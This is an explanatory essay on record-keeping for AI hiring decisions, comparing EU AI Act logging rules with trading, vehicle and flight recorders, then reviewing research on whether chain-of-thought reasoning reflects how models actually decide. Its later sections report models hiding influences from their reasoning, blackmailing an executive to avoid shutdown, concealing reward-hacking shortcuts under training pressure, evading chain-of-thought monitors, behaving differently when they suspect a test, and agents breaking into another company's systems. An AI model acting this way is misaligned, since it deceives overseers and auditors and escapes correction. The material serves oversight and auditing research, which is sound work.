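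VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association that sells advice on the subject, lists the information the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors, such as error codes, severity and attempts to recover. A search for "project manager" that misses applicant 58 produces no error, because the software correctly finds every application containing that phrase. The international draft lists decisions among the things a log can include, but as discrete choices such as approving a transaction, without the rejected options.

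Its drafters acknowledge that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that logging adds cost and can slow the system down. Those are good reasons not to fix every field in advance, but they don't explain why the drafters couldn't set a minimum for a familiar use such as hiring and let firms add to it.

The Commission could still narrow the provider's choice. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among the Commission's work for 2026. These could recommend particular fields to record for hiring systems, but couldn't make them compulsory.

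### What system logs miss about people

Most logging tools record what software does, but many important failures happen between the software and the people using it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, therefore argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes recording six more things, illustrated below for the hiring pipeline.

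| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Transfers of authority | the hiring manager lets the agent reject applicants without asking |
| The system's declared and observed roles | the manual describes the list as advice, but the recruiter never changes it |
| Oversight checkpoints | the recruiter reviews the list before approving it |
| Repair episodes | the recruiter notices a misread CV and has the software read it again |
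| Grounding signals | the recruiter and the agent confirm what "management experience" means |
| Final ownership of the decision | the recruiter, not the agent, is responsible for the list |

Comparing declared and observed roles is especially useful because it can reveal what no single run shows. Suppose the recruiter has approved the last 40 lists without changing a name. Each log would contain a valid approval, but the 40 logs together would suggest that the agent is making the decisions.

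The paper illustrates its proposal with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him, and the tribunal disagreed. A field recording who owned the decision would have addressed that dispute directly. But these examples are little evidence of how often such records would settle hiring disputes, since one is invented and the other is about customer service.

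The legal argument is weaker than the practical one. Lawmakers required records of who verifies results only for remote biometric identification, so it is hard to argue that Article 12 implicitly requires them for hiring, let alone that it requires records of transfers of authority and repair episodes. Article 14 is a better legal basis for the proposal because it covers human oversight.

Logging each component in more detail may still not record the whole decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) lists six properties that a record needs for someone to reconstruct a decision, and suggests using them to make Article 12 more specific. The properties work for fixed rules and for systems that combine rules with models. But when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole decision. The paper proposes a common protocol for tracing what passes between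 agents, though it doesn't formally specify it.

### Rules outside the EU

Since October 2025, regulations from California's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU's minimum. The data include the system's inputs and outputs, so the 160 scores would probably qualify, as would the agent's comparisons if the software saved them. But employers only have to keep data that exist, so the regulations don't require an agent to write comparisons.

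New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity but doesn't cover individual decisions.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's law. Operators of "high-impact" AI must be able to explain a result and the main criteria behind it, as far as technically feasible, and must keep documents about their safety measures. Like the two American rules, the Act sets no minimum level of detail for the record of a single decision.

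### Clocks in financial trading

Financial regulators had to decide how precisely to record time because computers place orders far faster than people can. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/574, which applied from January 2018, set for each kind of trading how far a firm's clock may differ from Coordinated Universal Time (the world's reference for civil time) and the smallest unit its timestamps must show.

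| Activity of the trading firm | Largest clock error | Timestamp unit |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond or finer |
| Most other electronic trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond or finer |
| Trading by voice | 1 second | 1 second or finer |

The European Securities and Markets Authority drafted the figures, and the Commission adopted them. The figures help investigators put orders from different firms and exchanges in sequence. For example, a trader may place large orders they intend to cancel to move the price for a trade elsewhere. To detect this, an investigator has to know whether the large orders came before the trade.

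A timestamp can be precise even when the clock behind it is inaccurate. Suppose two high-frequency firms record orders 70 microseconds apart. Each timestamp shows single microseconds, but one clock may be 100 microseconds fast and the other 100 slow, so the recorded sequence is certain only if the gap exceeds 200 microseconds. Finer timestamps wouldn't help without better clocks. A hiring log with times to the millisecond could be just as misleading if the clocks on the agent's server and the recruiter's computer differed by ten seconds.

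The cost depends on the speed of trading. A high-frequency firm needs specialised clocks and must document how it traces its time to the reference, while a telephone broker can use an ordinary computer clock. Firms must also identify exactly where in their systems they apply the timestamp. Otherwise, two firms with accurate clocks could record different moments, such as when an order is created and when it leaves the building.

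In 2025 the Commission replaced the regulation with Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, under a law that extended the clock requirements to more kinds of firm. Other EU rules require firms to keep data on their orders for five years and to identify the person or algorithm primarily responsible for an investment decision. The records include orders that a firm placed, changed or cancelled, but not trades that its algorithm evaluated and never placed.

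### Crash recorders in cars

In 2006, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a rule, 49 CFR Part 563, that specifies what event data recorders in cars must capture. The rule doesn't require cars to have a recorder, but any recorder installed must store at least fifteen data elements, including speed, braking, throttle position and whether the driver wore a seat belt. Until recently, the recorder had to save speed, throttle and braking twice a second for the last five seconds before a crash.

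Five seconds of recording can be too short to show investigators what a driver did to avoid a crash. In 2015 Congress told NHTSA to find out how long the recording should be. Researchers studied how drivers behaved before rear-end collisions, crashes at junctions and cases of cars leaving the road, and found that 20 seconds would cover the period needed in about 90% of cases. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted that figure, raised the rate to ten readings a second, and gave most manufacturers until September 2027 to comply.

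For the three measurements, this raises the number of readings from about 30 to about 600. Storing 600 numbers takes almost no memory, but manufacturers have to redesign any recorders that lack the capacity.

The recorder needs to keep these readings only after a crash. The rule defines the trigger as a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and before the trigger new readings can overwrite old ones. An employer has no such trigger, because nothing unusual happens in the pipeline when it rejects applicant 31, and the complaint may arrive months later. The employer must therefore keep records of all 200 applications at least until the deadline for complaints has passed.

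### Flight recorders

American rules require the flight data recorder on an airliner manufactured after August 2002 to store 88 parameters and keep the last 25 hours of data. The sampling rate varies with how quickly each quantity can change. The recorder stores altitude and airspeed once a second but vertical acceleration eight times a second, because a jolt can be over in a fraction of a second.

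The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these numbers, often after accidents that investigators struggled to explain. In September 1994, USAir Flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh and killed all 132 people on board. Its recorder stored 13 parameters, but not the position of the rudder or the pilots' pedals. Investigators suspected that the rudder had moved the wrong way, but they had to infer its movement from other data and simulations, and took more than four years to reach a conclusion. In 1997 the FAA greatly expanded the list of parameters, including those for the flight controls.

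The costs were mostly for sensors and wiring, especially on aircraft already in service. The FAA therefore required fewer parameters for older aircraft, as few as 18 for many of those manufactured before October 1991. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by setting a lower minimum for existing systems rather than exempting them.

A separate recorder stores the sound in the cockpit. For years, American rules required it to keep at least the last two hours. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The recorder kept running after the crew landed safely, and it overwrote the sound from the incident before anyone secured it. Accident investigators had recommended a 25-hour minimum since 2018, and Congress wrote that figure into law in 2024.

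### What carries over to AI decisions

The best thing to borrow from these rules is how regulators set the minimums. NHTSA chose 20 seconds based on a study of real driving, and the FAA added flight-control data after investigators had needed it but didn't have it. A regulator of hiring systems could collect a few hundred past complaints, work out which facts would have settled each one, and set the minimum to cover most of them. Applicants whose cases fell outside that minimum would still get no answer, just as 20 seconds of data misses the start of about one crash in ten.

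The numbers in the trading, car and aircraft rules carry over to AI only where AI records have units with an agreed meaning. A kilometre per hour means the same in every car, and an order to buy 500 shares means the same to both parties. Much of the hiring pipeline is also easy to count: applications opened, searches run, scores, removals by the filter, and names that the recruiter changed. A rule could require all of these, with times to the second, and an auditor could easily check whether anything was missing. Those rules also suggest setting retention periods by how long disputes take to emerge, which for hiring would often mean more than six months.

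A reasoning step has no such unit. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for software agents, with entries for the prompt, the agent's thought, each tool call and the reply. The paper notes that no widely adopted standard exists for tracing and governing such agents. In its format, a "thought" is the chain of thought that the agent's software captures. One product might store the hiring agent's 14 written comparisons as a single entry, while another stores a separate entry for each. If the law required at least ten reasoning entries per decision, the second product would pass and the first would fail, even though both stored the same text.

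Mahale reports that, according to a survey of the field, researchers have proposed metrics for how well a record traces an agent's execution but haven't agreed on how to define or test them. Until they do, a minimum number of reasoning steps would be largely meaningless.

The rules for cockpit voice recorders avoid this problem. Pilots' conversation has no agreed unit either. Regulators specified which microphones to record and for how many hours, without trying to define a unit, and left investigators to interpret the recordings. A rule for AI could likewise require providers to keep, for a fixed period, all the text an agent writes during a run, without defining a step. For the hiring agent, this would preserve all 14 comparisons however the software divides them.

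A cockpit recording contains only what the pilots said aloud, so it won't show whether the captain silently considered another runway. Likewise, an AI agent's text won't show alternatives that the agent evaluated but didn't write down.

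## Whether the record shows how the model actually decided

The reason in applicant 31's record is that applicant 112 has five years' experience of managing a team and applicant 31 has two. It comes from text that the agent wrote before saving the list. The record is faithful only if this difference in experience decided the last place on the list. Nobody can establish that just by storing the text word for word or reading it more carefully.

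### How a reason can differ from a cause

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through many layers. The numbers inside the layers, called activations, hold what the model has worked out so far, and only the chosen token comes out as text. Later tokens depend on the text already written, so a chain of thought can affect the decision, but most of the calculation happens in the layers and is never written out.

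A model may settle on an answer early and then write reasons that fit it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes work by Boppana and colleagues, who read models' activations and found that models often commit to an answer early in the chain of thought but keep writing as if still working it out. An influence can also have small effects throughout the reasoning. For example, an applicant's name might make the agent slightly more likely to mention a weakness than a strength at a dozen different points. An auditor would struggle to detect this because every sentence could be true.

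Training doesn't necessarily correct either problem. If a developer rewards a model only for right answers, nothing directly pushes its reasoning to be a true account of how it reached them.

### Planting a hint

In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. If it doesn't, the model has probably left out what changed its answer. An auditor could test the hiring agent the same way by adding a note to application 112 that the hiring manager knows the applicant, then checking whether the application does better and whether the reasoning mentions the note.

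Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that models followed hints, such as an expert's supposed answer, without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young (2026) reports their results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign of honesty. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

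Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 exam questions, using the same six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged an authority's opinion 53.9% of the time, but a supposed earlier answer of their own only 35.5% of the time. This is a concern for hiring, because an agent that can see last month's shortlist might follow it without writing that it did.

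The percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 74.4% of cases. The figure rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed. It was only 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning treated the hint as a reason for the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when the panel was used, at 98.9%, but seventh when Claude was the judge, at 68.3%.

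Most of the disagreement was about whether mentioning a hint is enough for the reasoning to count as faithful. A model might write that the professor favours B, say it will work the problem out itself, and arrive at B. The panel would probably accept this and Claude might not. Of 2,034 cases with hints of this kind, the panel accepted 883 that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the panel rejected. Young doesn't claim that any of the graders is right. A rule that required reasoning to be "90% faithful" would therefore mean little unless it also specified the grader.

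The most useful result for anyone designing a record may be where models acknowledge hints. Reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the answer that users see. Young searched both texts for keywords in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
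| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used the keywords in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its 819 answers. An employer that kept only the final explanation would lose most of the evidence. Some providers don't release the full chain of thought. These figures are approximate, because a keyword such as "source" can appear by chance and the search can miss a paraphrase.

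Planted hints also differ from the influences that matter most in hiring. Nearly all of these hints were misleading, and a model may be more likely to mention something suspicious. Young reports that when Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single pair of answers can't prove that the hint caused the change, since a model may switch by chance. Hint tests are better for estimating how often a model omits a certain kind of influence than for settling one applicant's case.

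### What written reasoning is good for

Reasoning that omits some causes can still be informative. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests whether a second model, called a monitor, can predict something about a model's behaviour from what the first model wrote. Its 13 evaluations include planted changes like the hints above, problems with only a few possible methods of solution, and tasks where researchers can check independently whether the model cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. They also did better when the reasoning was longer. But monitors did very badly on a test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

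OpenAI also asked models about their decisions afterwards, with the original reasoning still in view. This generally helped monitors, but the new reasoning that the models wrote before replying helped more than the replies themselves. An auditor who questions the hiring agent about applicant 31 should therefore also ask for the reasoning it wrote before replying.

A real incident in 2026 supports the same view. OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded that monitoring the agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

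Yan and colleagues built a small monitor that judges whether a stated factor shaped a model's reasoning or merely appeared in it. Its average score was 70 out of 100 when they described the factor precisely. The score multiplies the share of real cases caught by the share of other cases cleared, so a monitor that was right about 84% of the time on both would get 70. When the final output couldn't confirm a behaviour, they took the correct label from the reasoning text, so scores based on those labels don't measure how often the monitor misses an influence that the text leaves out.

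Written reasoning is the best evidence when a model can't do the task without it. In a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this in which the model had to secretly solve a hard maths problem while writing software, and hide the answer in its code. The problems normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that could see all the model's writing and actions always detected the extra work.

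Models can do more and more without writing anything, though. The UK AI Security Institute measured how long a person would need to solve the hardest competition maths problems that a model gets right half the time with no written reasoning. OpenAI reports 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, though the second figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. A recruiter takes a few minutes to compare two job applications. Judging people is different from solving maths problems, but it would be unwise to assume that a hiring agent has to write down its comparison to make it.

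OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are shorter than its predecessor's, more often empty, and less useful to monitors. In one test, adding a patient's own opinion to a medical question shifted the model's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". However, GPT-6 Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than its predecessor's did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found its November model even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

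### Removing a source and running the agent again

Another approach is to ignore the model's explanation, change something and see whether the result changes. Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Visible Reasoning*, published in October, tried this on an agent that gives advice after consulting several sources. Their software ranks the sources by how much each seems to have influenced the answer. It doesn't ask the model. It converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and scores each source as

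S = 0.4 F + 0.3 A + 0.2 P + 0.1 D

where F is the source's similarity to the final answer, A its average similarity to the reasoning steps, P the share of those steps that it resembles closely, and D a measure of how directly it led to the answer.

To check the ranking, they removed the top source, ran the agent again and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one. They then did the same with the bottom source.

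| Advice on | Similarity after removing the top source | Similarity after removing the bottom source |
|---|---|---|
| A student's career | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Buying Nvidia shares | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| A trip to Tokyo | 0.75 | 0.89 |

In all three cases, removing the top source changed the answer more. In the career example, the top source was the student's social media, and without it the agent recommended becoming a data scientist instead of a policy analyst. That is good evidence that the recommendation depended on social media, whatever reason the agent gave.

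The evidence for the ranking method is weaker. A source the agent quotes at length resembles the answer and so tends to rank high. Removing it also removes the quotations, which makes the new answer look different even if the advice is the same. The paper reports no comparison runs with every source in place, so some of the change may be due to chance. For the shares, the four sources had nearly equal scores, between 0.66 and 0.70, yet removing the top one had a much larger effect than removing the bottom one. The experiments also used made-up data and one old model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

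An auditor of the hiring pipeline should therefore measure the agent's decisions, such as how often applicant 31 makes the shortlist, rather than how similar its explanations are.

### Removing a sentence from the reasoning

The same method works on the chain of thought. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, keep the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, have the model write something different in its place, and let it continue to a decision. After 100 such continuations, they compare the decisions with those the model reaches when the sentence stays. They measure a sentence's importance as

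I = D(p without the sentence ‖ p with the sentence)

where p is the distribution of decisions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a yes-or-no decision, a shift between 50% and 53% gives about 0.002, and a shift between 50% and 80% about 0.22.

When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model often writes the same thought again a few lines later, which would make an important sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing the idea until it no longer reappears, and count how many attempts this takes.

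They applied the method to a scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI assistant that has access to its emails, one of which reveals an executive's affair. Some models blackmail the executive, and their reasoning includes sentences about protecting their own survival. These sentences had little effect on the decision, although they look like the motive. The models stopped producing them after one to four removals, and losing them changed the decision by only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. An earlier study, *Thought Anchors* (2025), also ranks planning sentences among the most influential, along with sentences in which a model expresses doubt or changes course, and above those that recall facts or calculate.

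This shows that the most striking reason in a record can have almost no effect on the outcome. The models could still have had a drive to survive in their activations that didn't depend on those sentences. An auditor who finds a shocking sentence in the hiring agent's reasoning should test whether it affected the decision before relying on it as evidence.

Macar and colleagues also tested how the model Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, changing only the name on the résumé to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Bias of this kind almost never appears in a chain of thought. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought, grouped similar sentences and measured how each group affected the decision. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model towards rejection, and mentions of skills irrelevant to the job, such as speaking Spanish,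 often did too.

The model used some of these sentences more for one group of candidates than for another. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between decisions about Black women and white men. That figure comes from a statistical model, not from removing sentences, and the effect was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Still, it suggests that a bias can affect decisions through the reasoning without being stated there. An auditor would have to compare many runs with different candidate names to see whether the model applied a reason such as "overqualified" evenly.

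Hints that a model doesn't mention seem to influence its reasoning gradually. Macar and colleagues took 40 chains of thought in which a model had followed a professor's hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening sentences of each into a new run with no hint, then repeated this with progressively more of the text. As they included more, the model became more likely to give the professor's answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. Across their runs, the word "Wait", which often comes before a correction, appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. They call this nudged reasoning and doubt that a monitor could find a specific lie in it.

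Auditors who try this should have the model generate the replacement sentences. When the researchers inserted sentences written by themselves or by another model, the model often ignored them and the effects were small. The method also takes a lot of computation. With 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of thought of 200 sentences needs 20,000 continuations, which might be practical for one serious complaint but not for every rejection.

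### Deleting one of the alternatives

An auditor can also use reruns to test the list of alternatives in a decision record. Suppose the record for the last place lists applicant 31 as the nearest rival to 112, who was chosen. The auditor can delete 112 and run the agent repeatedly to see who takes the place. If 31 usually does, the record is right. If applicant 140 usually does, the agent probably preferred 140 to 31 all along, even if its written comparisons never mentioned 140. Deleting 31 instead would reveal little, because if 112 beat 31 fairly, 112 should still win when 31 isn't there.

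An auditor can check whether rejected alternatives were listed only for show by deleting them and running the agent again. If the record lists applicants 9, 54 and 188 as the rejected alternatives, and deleting all three changes neither the shortlist nor the agent's reasons, those applicants probably played no part in the decision. If the agent still picks applicant 112 but now justifies the choice by a qualification instead of experience, the original reason may have been chosen to suit the comparison.

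The auditor needs enough runs to rule out chance. With 50 runs before the deletion and 50 after, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be luck. With 500 of each, the margin falls to about 6 points. The auditor should also shuffle the order of the files in every run, because deleting one moves others up the list and models can favour whoever comes first. Reruns show what the agent tends to do with these applications, but to get closer to what it did that morning, the auditor would need the saved random numbers and probabilities from the original run.

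### Candidates held inside the model

A complete record of a model's output can still omit alternatives that the model considered. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its activations already represented two possible last words for that line, "rabbit" and "habit". It normally wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote one ending in "green".

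The model represented at least two candidate rhymes, but neither appeared in its output until the end of the line. When the researchers changed the selected word, the line changed too, which is strong evidence that the model planned the line around that word but weaker evidence that it compared the candidates as a person might. A rhyme is an easy case because each option is a single familiar word. A representation of "applicant 31 as a possible tenth name" would be harder to find, and the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

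### Matching a diagram to the network

An auditor would often like to confirm a simple account of a decision, such as "the model compares years of experience and picks the applicant with more". Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network really works like that. Researchers draw the account as a diagram of causes and effects, then look for a part of the network that corresponds to each step. For the hiring agent, the test might go as follows:

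1. Run the model on the real pair, in which 112 has five years' experience and 31 has two. It picks 112.
2. Run it on an altered pair, in which 112 has one year and 31 has six. It picks 31.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations that supposedly hold the result of the comparison with those from the second run.
4. See which applicant the model picks. If the diagram is right, it now picks 31, although the application it has read still gives 31 only two years.

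Researchers repeat this with many pairs and count how often the diagram predicts the result. A high score is better evidence than a written reason because it comes from changing the supposed cause. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) that auditors, certifiers and insurers could rely on such tests to verify how a model reaches its decisions.

It is hard to find the part of the network to replace. The result of a comparison is rarely stored in one neuron, so researchers use a mathematical map that converts activations into the steps of the diagram and back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any diagram. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task of completing a sentence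 with the right person's name. The diagram still predicted the results of the interventions perfectly, because the map had in effect learned to perform the computation that the diagram attributed to the network.

With a simple map, such as one that only rotates the activations, the test can fail, so passing it is stronger evidence. But a simple map works only if the network stores the information in a simple form, which it may not. An auditor who receives a diagram as evidence should ask how complicated the map was, and whether the same kind of map also fits an untrained network or a rival diagram, such as "picks the applicant with the higher score", because then the match is worthless as evidence. Sengupta and colleagues accept that several explanations may fit the same behaviour, and warn that persuasive stories about a network's insides could give auditors false confidence.

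### Turning activations into text

For many purposes, an auditor only needs to know whether a particular fact influenced the model, not how the whole network works. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise something in the model's activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. For the hiring agent, a probe might detect that the model was about to rely on a note from the hiring manager. But someone has to choose what to look for and train the probe on known examples.

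Newer tools describe a model's internal activity in words, so an auditor doesn't have to know in advance what to look for. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activity in each layer into words at every token the model writes. This shows how ideas arise in the layers and whether they reach the text. They then train a classifier on these traces to find where the written reasoning differs from the model's internal computation.

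An auditor should treat such a translation with caution because, like the chain of thought, it can be wrong. If the translation mentions an applicant's age and the chain of thought doesn't, the auditor has good reason to change the age and rerun the agent, but does not yet have proof of discrimination.

### What an auditor may infer

An admission in the chain of thought is usually stronger evidence than the lack of one. If the agent wrote that it would skip applicants over 50, an auditor has good grounds to investigate at once, but age may still have mattered even if the agent wrote nothing about it. The same caution applies to each kind of evidence about applicant 31 in the table.

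| Evidence | What the auditor may infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reason | the agent wrote that 31 had less experience, and the auditor can check that fact | whether experience affected the choice |
| The full chain of thought | which applicants and grounds the agent discussed in writing | influences and applicants that it left out |
| Planted hints | how often this model omits a certain kind of influence | whether it omitted one in this case |
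| Reruns with a source or applicant changed | whether the agent's choice depends on that source or applicant | whether the original run went the same way |
| Reruns with a sentence removed | whether that step in the reasoning affects the choice | why the model wrote it |
| Probes and translations | what information the model probably held | whether the model used it, unless changing it alters the choice |

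The decision record could have separate fields for the reason the agent wrote and for any factor that changed the result in a rerun. In applicant 31's case, the auditor can restore the two pages the software failed to read and run the agent another 50 times. If 31 then makes the shortlist in 45 runs instead of 24, the missing pages lowered the applicant's chances, whether or not the agent's written reason was the true one.

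## How being audited changes what is recorded

Suppose a regulator begins to fine employers whose decision records look bad. The provider of the hiring agent then has a reason to train it to write records that look good, and the recruiter has a reason to write such records by hand. Whoever writes the records can avoid a penalty for an entry such as "skipped applicants over 50" by no longer skipping those applicants or by no longer writing it down. If most writers choose the second, the discrimination continues and the auditor loses the best evidence of it.

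### A penalty that reached the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Models often find shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem, so developers penalise those. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which such a penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

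*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

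Auditors can rely less on records that mention no shortcut. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 200 of 1,000 tasks and never admits to one it didn't take. At the first rate, 22 of the 822 records that mention no shortcut conceal one, or 2.7%. At the second rate, 73 of 873 do, or 8.4%. Admissions are as reliable as before, but a record that mentions no shortcut is about three times as likely to conceal one.

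Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect on a hiring agent could be much larger or smaller. But OpenAI had reported the same effect in a 2025 experiment. When it penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, the model wrote about cheating less but kept cheating.

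This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because text that omits the shortcut scores higher and training makes it more likely. A hiring provider could cause the same problem without noticing. If its compliance team marks down every decision record that mentions age, and passes those ratings to the people who train the agent's next version, that version will probably mention age less. The ratings won't show whether age also has less influence on its decisions.

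### Models that can tell someone is watching

A model might also adapt its record during a run, without further training. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a test in which models had to follow an instruction about their chain of thought, such as avoiding the word "chromosome" while reasoning about a genetics question. Most managed it less than 10% of the time, and telling them someone was monitoring them raised the rate by at most four percentage points.

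That is less reassuring now than it was in March 2026. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test didn't exist yet. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's newer model can often defeat monitoring of its chain of thought when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers.

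Suspecting a test can change what a model does as well as what it writes. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes work by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research in which removing a model's suspicions of being tested from its reasoning made it act covertly more often, and adding them made it do so less often. These suspicions seem to appear mostly in actual tests. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, six OpenAI models wrote that they might be in an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. An auditor who reruns the hiring agent should therefore use the original files and instructions, so that the rerun looks like ordinary work.

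### Why a watched expert may conform

Auditors also see what the recruiter does. Suppose recruiters must record a reason for every change they make to the agent's list, but not for approving it. A recruiter who thinks applicant 31 deserves the last place on the list can then either overrule the software and explain why in writing, or approve the list without recording the disagreement.

The economist Andrea Prat modelled this kind of choice in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005). In the model, an expert receives private evidence, chooses an action, and wants to appear able. It helps the employer to see the consequences of the action, but seeing the action itself can hurt the employer, because the expert may ignore good evidence and do what people expect an able expert to do.

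In an invented example, an agent fills the last place on each of 200 shortlists and chooses the right applicant 70% of the time. Half of the lists go to able recruiters, who can always tell which applicant is better, and half go to weak recruiters, whose evidence is no more reliable than a coin flip.

| | Evidence favours the agent's choice | Evidence favours someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Able recruiters | 70 lists | 30 lists |
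| Weak recruiters | 50 lists | 50 lists |

If everyone follows their evidence, able recruiters make 58% of the approvals (70 of 120) but only 38% of the changes (30 of 80). An employer that sees only what recruiters did will therefore think less of those who change the list, and recruiters who care about their reputation will stop changing it. This causes the two harms that Prat identifies. First, decisions get worse, because 45 of the 80 changes were right. If everyone approves the list, 140 of the 200 decisions are right, compared with 150 when everyone follows the evidence. Second, the employer can no longer tell able recruiters from weak ones, because they all behave the same way.

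The result depends on the numbers in the example. If the agent were right only half the time, approving its list would be no sign of ability, and recruiters would have no reason to conform. The problem also disappears in this example if the employer later learns who was right, because recruiters then do best by following their evidence. Prat shows that conformity can persist even then, though observing actions tends to do less harm when the consequences are visible too. The problem is likely to persist in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

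### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence on real experts comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff taped its meetings to help write the minutes. Members believed the tapes were then recorded over, but the staff had kept transcripts. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged this in October 1993 under pressure from Congress, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts and to release those of later meetings after five years. Researchers therefore have a nearly word-for-word record of how members talked before they expected the public to read what they said.

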